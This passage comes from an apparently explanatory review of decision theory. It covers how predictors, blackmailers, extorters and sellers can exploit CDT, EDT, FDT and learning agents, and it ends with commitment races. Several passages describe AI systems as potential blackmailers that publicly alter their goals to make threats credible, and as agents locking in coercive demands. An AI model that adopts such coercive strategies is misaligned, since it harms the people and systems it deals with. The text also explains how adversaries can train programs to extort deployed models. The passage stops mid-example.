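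Schwarz also discusses a case by Dmitri Gallow in which his own version of CDT recommends the act that loses money. An agent must take box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle (B after A, C after B, A after C). A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. She has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent takes A. If the predictor foresaw a swap to B, A contains the debt and B is empty. If she foresaw no swap, A is empty and B contains $100. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so paying $60 to swap looks $40 better than keeping A.

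The CDT agent therefore always swaps. If the predictor is right, the CDT agent pays $60 for an empty box, while an EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the set-up favours EDT agents, much as Newcomb's problem does. Even if he is right, the predictor still has the $60. But she would need a victim that couldn't refuse to play, because a CDT agent would foresee the loss.

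Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different fix, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities instead of one and judges each option by the set under which that option does worst. If B1 is probably empty on one set and B2 is probably empty on another, the buyer declines both. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more on every set. But it will also turn down some good offers when it is unsure of the odds.

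Risk aversion gives weaker protection. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, considers the Frustrater, a case where an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. The boxes contain $100 between them, and a predictor has tried to put it where the agent won't find it. An ordinary CDT agent always values at least one of the boxes at $50 or more, so it never takes the envelope. Solomon shows that a risk-averse CDT agent can prefer the envelope. In one of his examples, the agent squares its probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so a 1/2 chance counts as only 1/4.

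In the Adversarial Offer, an agent with this attitude that gave each box a 50% chance of containing $3 would value either box at (0.25 × $3) − $1 = −$0.25, and refuse. But this caution only means that the seller has to predict more accurately, because she can offer a larger prize. Any prize above $4 will tempt the agent whatever its probabilities, and she can choose one that is profitable on average if she is right more than 75% of the time. At 90% accuracy, she could offer $5 and gain an average of 50 cents.

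*Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* proposes changing what CDT counts as a cause. It describes a scheme that tricks a CDT agent choosing among options with unknown payoffs if the agent treats causation as physical processes ordered in time. An agent avoids the trap if it takes its own perspective into account and uses structural causal models, which represent causes as constraints on what can vary in a system.

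### Would a CDT agent pay to be unpredictable?

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed imagines that Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for you there. For a small fee, a merchant will let you choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. Paying seems sensible because it raises your chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. But a CDT agent thinks at least one of the cities has a 50% or greater chance of being safe, so it sees no advantage in the coin. The agent declines even in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where the coin costs $1 and survival is worth $1,000,000.

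Schwarz replies, in a post also called *Dicing with death*, that the result depends on what Death can predict. If Death can't foresee how the agent's indecision will end, the indecision already works as a free coin toss, and an EDT agent that pays the merchant wastes the fee. EDT does better only if Death can foresee how the indecision will end but not how the merchant's coin will land. Schwarz argues that CDT has no stable recommendation in that case, because an agent sure it would use the coin would prefer to save the fee and go straight to one of the cities. He still ranks deciding to toss the coin as the best of the unstable options.

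In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu doubts that Death could have this combination of powers, because past behaviour is a poor guide to an unprecedented choice, and even a perfect simulation of the agent's deliberation would show only that it ends in a tie. This may be true of people, but a simulation of a deterministic program would also reproduce how the program breaks ties.

Lu then compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalties. One watches the kicker's movements. The other picks a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. A gadget can randomise the direction of the kick at the last moment, but leaves a small scar. Lu thinks the gadget is worth using only against the goalkeeper who watches, because the other has already decided. But a kicker who used it against the second goalkeeper would score about half the time instead of 1%, if that goalkeeper really saves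 99% of ordinary kicks.

Solomon argues that the coin isn't worth its price, because it improves the agent's chances only if Death has picked the city where the agent would otherwise have gone, and worsens them if he hasn't. But Death has almost always picked that city. Solomon notes that aversion to risk makes no difference here, because the coin is as risky as either city.

Whether or not causal decision theory (CDT) is the right account of rationality, a designer should know that a CDT agent won't pay even a dollar to become less predictable once its opponent has made a prediction. It would pay beforehand, when paying could still affect the prediction.

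### XOR blackmail

EDT agents refuse the Adversarial Offer, but a predictor can exploit them with a letter. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benya Fallenstein, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he asked for it by letter. He sends the letter only if the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. The letter explains this rule. The case is called XOR Blackmail after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

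An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, the house must be free of termites and it will lose only $1,000, but if it refuses, the house must have termites and it will lose $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so the agent pays.

But the money does nothing to the termites. Suppose the house has a 1% chance of having them, and the predictor is never wrong.

| | House is sound (99%) | House has termites (1%) | Average loss |
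|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | Gets the letter, pays $1,000 | Gets no letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Owner who would refuse | Gets no letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An owner who would pay loses $990 more on average than one who would refuse, and never does better. Her willingness to pay affects only the circumstances in which the predictor contacts her.

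The scheme works even if the predictor makes many errors. If the predictor were right 90% of the time, an owner who received the letter would put the chance of termites at about 0.1% if she paid and 8.3% if she refused. An EDT agent would value that difference at about $82,000, far more than the $1,000 he asks for.

A CDT agent refuses, because its payment can't affect whether the house already has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend refusing, based on their functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure that a predictor may have modelled, and picks the output with the best results. Changing that output would change whether the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites.

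### Can EDT be defended?

EDT's defenders usually answer the smoking lesion with the "tickle defence". An agent that knows its own desires has already felt the urge to smoke, so it learns nothing more from smoking about whether it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that EDT can handle the lesion case this way. They also call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. But the defence doesn't help with the letter, where even an owner with perfect self-knowledge learns something about the termites from her choice. Ratification doesn't help either, since paying still looks best to an owner who knows she will pay.

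An owner who was completely certain that she would refuse would be safe, because EDT can't evaluate an act with zero probability. A designer could try to build in this certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a decision theory should identify the right act itself, rather than depend on someone else to identify it first and convince the agent that it will choose that act.

Among owners who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, as an evidentialist could point out. But this difference exists only because the predictor writes to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones.

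A better defence is that EDT gives the right advice before the letter arrives. At that point, a plan to refuse costs $990 less on average and is no evidence about termites, so an EDT agent would bind itself to refuse if it could. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that EDT's advice changes similarly in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An evidentialist can explain the change by what the agent has seen in the meantime, but a defender of CDT can't explain paying the seller on Monday that way. This makes EDT's inconsistency easier to justify, but EDT's earlier advice protects the owner only if she can bind herself to it before the letter comes.

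*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson, 2024) describes a game in which EDT predictably earns less than some versions of CDT. Weatherson uses it to answer evidentialists, who often argue that their theory must be right because one-boxers get rich. In the game, an agent sees how a fair coin landed, then publicly says "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted the agent's strategy hears this and guesses how the coin landed.

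| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin was heads, agent says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Coin was heads, agent says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Coin was tails, agent says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Coin was tails, agent says "down" | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends saying "up" after heads. After tails, an EDT agent expects 44 if it says "down", because the demon will have predicted this and will guess correctly. It expects 34 if it says "up", because the demon will have predicted that too and can only guess at random. So the EDT agent says "down", and its answer always reveals how the coin landed. It gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. An agent that always said "up" would reveal nothing and average 127.

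Weatherson concludes only that defenders of EDT can't rely on comparisons of average earnings, not that EDT is wrong. The game also shows how an opponent who predicts an agent's strategy can infer the agent's private information from its choices, even when each choice looks best at the time.

### Prizes that no deterministic agent can win

A perfect predictor can keep a deterministic agent from winning some prizes, whatever decision theory the agent follows. For example, the predictor can let the agent take one of two free boxes and put $1,000,000 in the one it will not take, so the agent always gets nothing.

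Oesterheld and colleagues use a simplified Adversarial Offer to show that this is a problem for the usual idea of a perfectly rational agent. A safe option pays 1/2. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program is deterministic, always picks the better option, and knows every logical truth, including what it will itself do. If it knows it will choose the safe option, the risky option pays 1, so it should choose the risky option. If it knows it will choose the risky option, that option pays 0, so it should choose the safe one. Either way, its choice contradicts what it knows, so no such program can exist, by what mathematicians call a diagonal argument.

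A predictor can also exploit an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who holds a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent loses every time, while agents that follow other decision theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to FDT, but admit they can't yet say precisely what makes a problem fair.

However, missing a prize is not a voluntary loss, and an agent that always takes the safe option still gets its 1/2. A designer can ask for an agent that refuses losing deals, though not for one that wins every prize. The theories differ in when they lead an agent to refuse.

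| Agent | Adversarial Offer | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with one set of probabilities | Buys a box | Refuses |
| CDT that judges each option by its worst set of probabilities | Refuses | Refuses |
| EDT | Refuses | Pays |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses |

### Learning to walk away

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality describes how an agent with limited computing power could learn to refuse bad offers from experience. The agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates what it will earn. It also considers a large set of hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

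- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than what it actually earns.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its savings. The highest bidder pays its bid, makes the decision and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of savings. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can occasionally bid again.

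In the simplified offer, one hypothesis always recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 1/2. That prediction is always right, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 1/2. The agent's estimates can't be too high on average either, so it must earn 1/2 on average. The risky option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must learn to take the safe option almost every time. It never has to work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently, the step where a CDT buyer goes wrong.

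Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one option in each decision guarantees at least a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently identify both the option and the guarantee, then the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run. An agent that can always walk away without loss therefore learns to stop losing money on average. The result also implies that the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

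The theory doesn't require the agent to randomise. Researchers often want learning algorithms to minimise regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have earned. In the simplified offer, only an agent that randomises can keep its regret low. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that minimising regret can make an agent poorer. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while an agent that always takes two boxes earns 1/4 and has no regret.

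The guarantee covers only long-run averages. An adversary can still take a lot from the agent before it learns, and smaller amounts afterwards, as long as the average loss shrinks towards zero. The agent's learning also doesn't protect it from a seller who meets each agent only once.

The guarantee doesn't stop XOR blackmail either. Suppose an agent of this kind receives many letters from a perfect predictor and treats each one as the start of a new decision. Its house is sound whenever it pays the $1,000 and has termites whenever it refuses. Paying therefore has the better guarantee, so the agent learns to pay.

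## Why does an agent that responds to incentives invite blackmail?

A CDT agent refuses XOR blackmail because its payment can't affect the termites. That reason doesn't apply when the blackmailer controls the harm and will call it off for a fee. Paying then prevents a larger loss, so CDT and EDT agents both pay. A blackmailer who foresees this has a reason to create the danger.

### When paying is the cheaper option

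*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case called counterfactual blackmail. An AI agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty obtains its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release and can be stopped only if the agent wires him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

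The game has two moves. The researcher keeps the virus or releases it, and if he releases it, the agent pays or refuses.

| Outcome | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the virus | $0 | $0 |
| He releases it and the agent pays | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| He releases it and the agent refuses | −$150 million | −$150 million |

Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent $50 million, so it pays. The researcher can see this in the code, so he expects to gain $100 million by releasing the virus and nothing by holding it back, and he releases it. If he had seen that the agent would refuse, he would have expected to lose $150 million by releasing the virus, and he would have kept it to himself. Paying is the agent's better choice after the release, but the researcher releases the virus only because he can predict that the agent will pay.

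With these figures, a risk-neutral blackmailer would profit on average whenever the chance of payment was above 60%, so the prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Someone might be that confident without reading the agent's code, just from knowing that it tries to minimise its losses.

A blackmailer who demands less must be surer that the agent will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version called mechanical blackmail, in which the blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She can start a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program. To profit on average, she must be more than 99.9% sure of being paid. If she were only 99% sure, she could still profit on average by demanding $11,000, since a CDT or EDT agent would pay anything under $1,000,000.

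An FDT agent refuses mechanical blackmail even after the letter arrives, because it compares what happens to agents that pay with what happens to agents that refuse. A perfect predictor never blackmails agents that refuse. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment. But if her error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and FDT would recommend paying. So FDT agents also respond to incentives, but to the incentives for being a certain kind of agent. If a blackmailer were known to target one in 500 refusers on purpose, and were prepared to lose $1,000,000 each time one of them refused, paying would be the better policy. CDT and EDT agents would both pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse before she made her prediction.

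### What makes a threat credible

Most blackmailers have little reason to carry out a threat once the victim refuses, but the researcher avoids this problem because the virus triggers the crash for him. If he had to trigger it himself after the agent refused, the crash would cost him $150 million and gain him nothing, so an agent that expected him to act in his own interest would ignore the threat. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up his own freedom to back down.

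Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can reduce his own freedom of action, as the researcher does by releasing a virus he can't recall. He can change his future payoffs so that backing down would leave him worse off than carrying out the threat. A ransomware gang does this if it depends on a reputation for publishing the files of victims who don't pay. Or he can manipulate risk by starting something that might cause the harm without any further decision by him.

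Slantchev also disproves the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the person who carries it out. Soares and Fallenstein's researcher stands to lose as much as the agent does. If he stood to lose $1 billion, the agent would have the same reason to pay, but the researcher would need to be about 91% sure of payment instead of 60%.

Software may be unusually good at making credible threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI system could become a better blackmailer by publicly changing its own goals so that others believed its threats. They point out that the victim must believe both that it will be harmed if it refuses and that it will be spared if it complies.

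The robber in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) fails the second of these tests. Parfit imagines that the robber breaks into his house, orders him to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to start shooting his children unless he does so within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Handing over the gold won't save the family, because the robber knows they could describe his car to the police, which gives him a reason to kill them all. But if Parfit ignores the threat, the robber will probably kill one child to prove that he means it.

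Parfit has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it and soon reels around the room, telling the man that he loves his children and so wants the man to kill them. The man tries torture, and Parfit begs him to continue. The man now has no way to get the safe opened, so he can only flee. He also has less reason to kill the family, since Parfit no longer seems capable of writing down a number plate.

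The threat depended on Parfit preferring a living child to a safe full of gold and acting on that preference. The drug stopped him from acting on it, and the man could see that it had. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational, although what he did under its influence was irrational, and that a theory of rationality is not at fault for recommending that he take it.

### Threats, warnings and offers

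A designer might try to get the drug's benefit without the madness by building an agent that behaves sensibly except that it never gives in to blackmail. The designer then needs a definition of blackmail that excludes ordinary purchases. Miller and colleagues give the example of a barista who won't hand over a latte unless the customer pays $3.95. An agent that refused every demand of the form "pay, or you will be worse off than if you had paid" would also refuse to buy the latte.

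They also describe two players who must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. One has altered its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80. Its demand for $80 seems close to blackmail, but a player who reasonably asks for $50 is also proposing a deal the other must accept to get anything.

Parfit calls the statement "I will do X unless you do Y" a warning if X would be worse only for you, and a threat if X would be worse for both of us. By this test, the barista is giving a warning, because she loses nothing by keeping the coffee, whereas the researcher with the virus is making a threat. The demands for $80 and $50 are both threats, since both players lose if there is no deal. A competitor who would profit from publishing an agent's secrets, but offers to keep quiet for a larger sum, is only giving a warning. The agent gains nothing by being known to ignore this competitor,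 who would publish the secrets anyway.

Another way to distinguish threats from offers is to choose a baseline, the situation the target would otherwise have been in. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the target worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it doesn't. Suppose a supplier has sold an agent parts for $10,000 a month for years, and now says it will stop unless the agent pays $12,000. This is a threat if the baseline is business as usual, but an offer if the baseline is a world without the supplier, since the agent would have had no parts there either.

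An adversary can sometimes change the baseline before making the demand. If the agent judges proposals against business as usual, a supplier can start delivering late every month, wait until lateness is normal, and then charge extra for delivering on time.

For an agent that wants to discourage threats, the most useful baseline is how the other party would have treated an agent it knew would refuse. The researcher would have left such an agent alone, so being known to refuse protects the agent. The barista would have kept the latte, so a customer gains nothing by being known never to pay. The supplier's case depends on facts missing from its message. If its costs have risen to $11,500, it would stop supplying an agent that insisted on the old price. If it still makes a profit at $10,000 and is just testing what the agent will accept, it would have left the price alone. The player who demands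 $80 is equally hard to judge, because the right response depends on whether it adopted that demand expecting others to give way. If two players both demand $80, neither gets anything.

An agent with a rule against blackmail therefore needs a definition, and anyone who knows the definition can look for demands that fall just outside it. A hacker who has encrypted a company's files might describe the ransom as a fee for data recovery. A broader definition would catch this trick, but it would make the agent refuse deals it should accept. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that would never pay blackmailers might still want to be able to bribe some enemies to join its side.

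### Extortion in repeated games

An adversary can also extort an agent without announcing anything, if the agent learns from experience which of its actions are rewarded. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that do this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. A player can guarantee itself an average of at least 1 by always defecting. Its surplus is the amount by which its average score exceeds 1.

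*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) explains that an extorter can make its own surplus a fixed multiple of its opponent's. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives an example in which the multiple is three. The extorter needs to remember only the previous round.

| Previous round | Extorter's score | Opponent's score | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
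|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This works because the extorter's chance of cooperating changes in proportion to its surplus minus three times the opponent's. That difference is −4, −13, 7 and 0 in the four rows. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the extorter's chance of cooperating next differs from its last move by those numbers divided by 26, or −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0. In the first row, for example, the extorter cooperated and will do so again with probability 11/13, a change of −4/26.

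Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The first four numbers, weighted by how often each row occurs, must therefore average zero too. So the extorter's average surplus is three times its opponent's, however the opponent plays.

The opponent can raise its own surplus only by raising the extorter's by three times as much, and it does best by cooperating in every round. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, while the opponent averages (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Two players who always cooperated would average 3 each. If the opponent always defects instead, both players soon score 1 in every round.

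An opponent that keeps adjusting its play to improve its score will therefore tend towards full cooperation, and Press and Dyson describe giving in as its best response. A player who understands the extorter's strategy faces an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. If such a player refuses, it loses 0.91 points a round and the extorter loses 2.73. Refusing could be worth the loss if the extorter might change its strategy in response. An agent that considers only how its own score has varied with its moves will never discover this.

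### How people responded to extortion

People don't always give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds for money against a computer program. They didn't tell the students what kind of opponent they had or how long the game would last. Thirty students faced one of two extortionate programs, and the other 30 faced one of two generous programs, which also rewarded cooperation but never aimed to earn more than their opponents.

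In theory, every student would have maximized their earnings by cooperating in every round. The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds against the generous programs but only 34.2% against the extorters. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

The extorters earned more than their human opponents, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorters. A student who cooperated 10% less often against the harsher extorter lost about 1.1 euro cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

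This resistance may depend on the circumstances. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments with longer games, in which people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned how their opponents behaved, they cooperated about as often with extorters as with generous programs, and the extortionate strategy earned more. More than half of the extorters averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

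People also try extortion. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that participants tried to get more than their opponents. They succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In other games, the attempts caused cooperation to break down.

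An agent that cares only about its own payoff is in a worse position than Hilbe's students because it has no concern for fairness that would lead it to refuse an unfair division. An adversary who knows this can expect it to settle at 1.91.

### Buyers that learn from their own results

A seller can exploit a learning agent by changing prices over time. Many learning algorithms have a no-regret guarantee, which means that in the long run they earn on average about as much as the best single option would have. Several of the most common ones are also mean-based, so they almost always choose the option with the highest total so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) shows that a seller can capture nearly all of what the purchases are worth to such a buyer.

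Suppose a seller offers a program one item a day for 1,000 days. The item is worth either 50 or 25 cents a day to the program, with equal probability, and the seller doesn't know which. He gives the item away for the first 500 days and then charges $1. The program keeps buying at $1 as long as its total gain from buying is above zero.

| Value of item | Gain from free items | Purchases at $1 | Total paid | Final gain |
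|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $250 | 500 | $500 | $0 |
| 25 cents | $125 | 167 | $167 | About $0 |

In both cases, the program pays as much as all its items were worth to it. The seller receives about $333 on average, but could have averaged no more than $250 by charging a fixed price. The buyer overpays late in the game because its early gains still make buying look worthwhile.

The seller misses some sales here because the program with the lower value stops buying after day 667. He can do better by offering more options and timing the prices carefully. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* proves that he can bring his revenue as close as he likes to the buyer's full value for the item in every round, apart from a loss that becomes negligible in a long game. The same scheme works whatever the range of possible values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023)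 extends the result to auctions with several bidders. The seller doesn't need to know which algorithm the bidders use, only that it is mean-based, a class that includes standard methods such as Multiplicative Weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader.

A bounded inductive agent is guaranteed to learn to do at least as well as it would by walking away, which protects it from the Adversarial Offer. That kind of guarantee doesn't help the buyer here, because the buyer never loses money overall. The seller takes only the profit that the buyer would have made at a fixed price.

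Some learning rules resist exploitation. A program that values the item at 50 cents would have stopped on day 667 with a gain of about $167 if it had bought exactly when a program with a value of 25 cents would have. A rule can check for such missed gains by comparing its results with those it would have had by buying as though the item were worth some other amount. If the buyer does at least as well as any of these alternatives in the long run, and never loses overall, the seller can't average more than he would by charging a fully rational buyer the best fixed price. In the example, he would earn $250 that way.

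A simpler defence is never to pay more than an item is worth. A program with this rule would take the 500 free items and then stop, and the seller would get nothing. But a seller who knows the buyer follows this rule can design a different auction for it. Cai and colleagues note that earlier work shows how to calculate the most profitable auction against a single mean-based buyer that never overbids, and identify obstacles to doing the same for several such buyers.

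### Agents that adapt during a single game

Modern AI models can also change their behaviour without changing their weights, the numbers they learned in training. They do this by using what has happened so far in a conversation or game, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether in-context learning also exposes an agent to extortion, using small neural networks that played a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds.

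Researchers first trained an agent against a wide variety of opponents with fixed strategies. It learned to identify the type of opponent it faced and switch to the best response within the game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to exploit the first one's adaptability by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms, and took a larger share of the rewards.

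When Weis and colleagues trained two of these extorters against each other, both became more cooperative. Each tried to shape the other's behaviour while also adapting to its opponent within the game, so they pushed each other towards cooperation. Further training reinforced the change.

The same thing happened without separate stages. Agents that played half their games against other learning agents and half against random fixed strategies ended up cooperating with one another. They defected if they never met the fixed strategies, or if the researchers told them at the start which opponent they were facing. In both cases the agents didn't need to work out whom they were playing, so they never developed the adaptability that made the cooperating agents open to extortion.

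Weis and colleagues see this as a promising route to cooperation between AI systems, since large models already learn in context and train on varied data. But their evidence comes from small networks playing one simple game, and the extorters became cooperative only when both could keep learning. A company that deploys an agent usually keeps its weights fixed. An adversary who can rent the same model and train a program against it is in the position of the second agent, which never had to cooperate on fair terms.

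## Does committing first protect an agent?

A blackmailer has no reason to threaten a victim that has visibly bound itself to refuse. Such a commitment is a step that fixes an agent's later choice and that others can observe or infer. Commitments can protect an agent, but others can also use them to attack it, and whoever commits first usually has the advantage.

### What a commitment buys

The standard example is a game called Chicken. Ann and Bob drive towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the results are worth these amounts, with Ann's first:

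| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Ann goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight. If Ann throws her steering wheel out the window and Bob sees her do it, he knows she will go straight. He can now lose 1 by swerving or 100 by crashing, so he swerves. Ann wins because she has given up her ability to avoid a crash.

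Commitments can also benefit both sides. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, describes two programs that can read each other's code before a prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Neither side can gain by submitting a different program, so both cooperate. Even CDT agents, which would defect if they could only choose between cooperating and defecting, have a reason to submit such a program.

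A standing refusal to give in to threats can protect an agent against blackmail. The stock-trading agent threatened with a market-crashing virus loses $100 million if the blackmailer knows it will pay. If he knows it will refuse, the agent loses $150 million when he releases the virus anyway and nothing when he doesn't. Refusing is therefore the better policy if the chance that he releases the virus anyway is below two in three.

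Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a starker case. Two men who can see each other's dispositions share a desert island. One of them always carries out his threats, and he makes the other work for him by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. Killing the bomber wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. But if the other man visibly became someone who ignores all threats, a further threat would only get them both killed, so the bomber would have no reason to make one.

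In Parfit's ending, the bomber forgets about the change and demands a coconut out of habit. The other man refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition to refuse but irrational to act on it here. He adds that the bomber was foolish not to threaten in advance to ignore any such change.

### Using commitment as a weapon

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The second player can then trigger a nuclear explosion that kills them both. Ordinarily the first player keeps the coin, because the second player wouldn't choose to die over it. But if the second player first installs a device that automatically triggers the explosion unless they receive the coin, the first player does best to hand it over.

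This norm-level exploit works on any agent that chooses its best response to the commitments it has observed, including ordinary CDT and EDT agents. The adversary only needs to be able to commit first and prove that it has.

A defender's commitment can become a target in the same way. Landis and Schwartzbach use the example of the letters of last resort, in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation deters attack if the enemy knows about it. But if the enemy has spies who will read the letter, and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if it calls for retaliation, the prime minister must either bring on an attack by ordering retaliation or leave the country defenceless by forbidding it. If Britain had committed first, it could have announced that it would attack any enemy that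 ordered retaliation, and that it would renounce retaliation if its enemies did too. The enemies' best response would have been to comply.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this advantage can push agents into committing dangerously early. His argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. They don't care, for instance, whether someone created a danger to extort them.

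Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up. Among such agents, one that commits early can control the behaviour of those that commit later. Each therefore wants to bind itself before it learns what the others have done, which leads to a commitment race.

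Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean first in the order in which an agent learns about others and makes its own choices, not first in time. An agent adapts its choices to the commitments it already knows about. Suppose a program written in 2030 predicts what a 2040 program will demand, then chooses its own demand to fit. If the 2040 program never considered the older one, the 2040 program committed first in this sense.

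An agent can therefore weaken its position just by thinking about its opponent. Free evidence helps an agent that interprets it correctly only if nobody behaves differently because the agent is looking, and Ann throws away the wheel because Bob is watching. If Bob had visibly put on a blindfold before she reached for the wheel, she would have gained nothing by throwing it away. Had she done so anyway, neither of them could have reacted to the other.

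The race is dangerous because an agent that commits sooner knows less. Kokotajlo compares it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either claiming most of a growing pot or passing. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to claim the pot just before the other does. In a commitment race, all the agents would benefit from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. If two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, they may lock in a disaster, like two drivers playing chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

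Kokotajlo described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and was not certain the problem was big. In 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about. He also noted that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

### Two demands for 60

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60% before they find out that their demands are incompatible.

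Suppose two agents must divide 100 units, and each can lock in a demand for either 60 or 40. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

| | Other demands 40 | Other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent demands 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent demands 60 | 60 | 0 |

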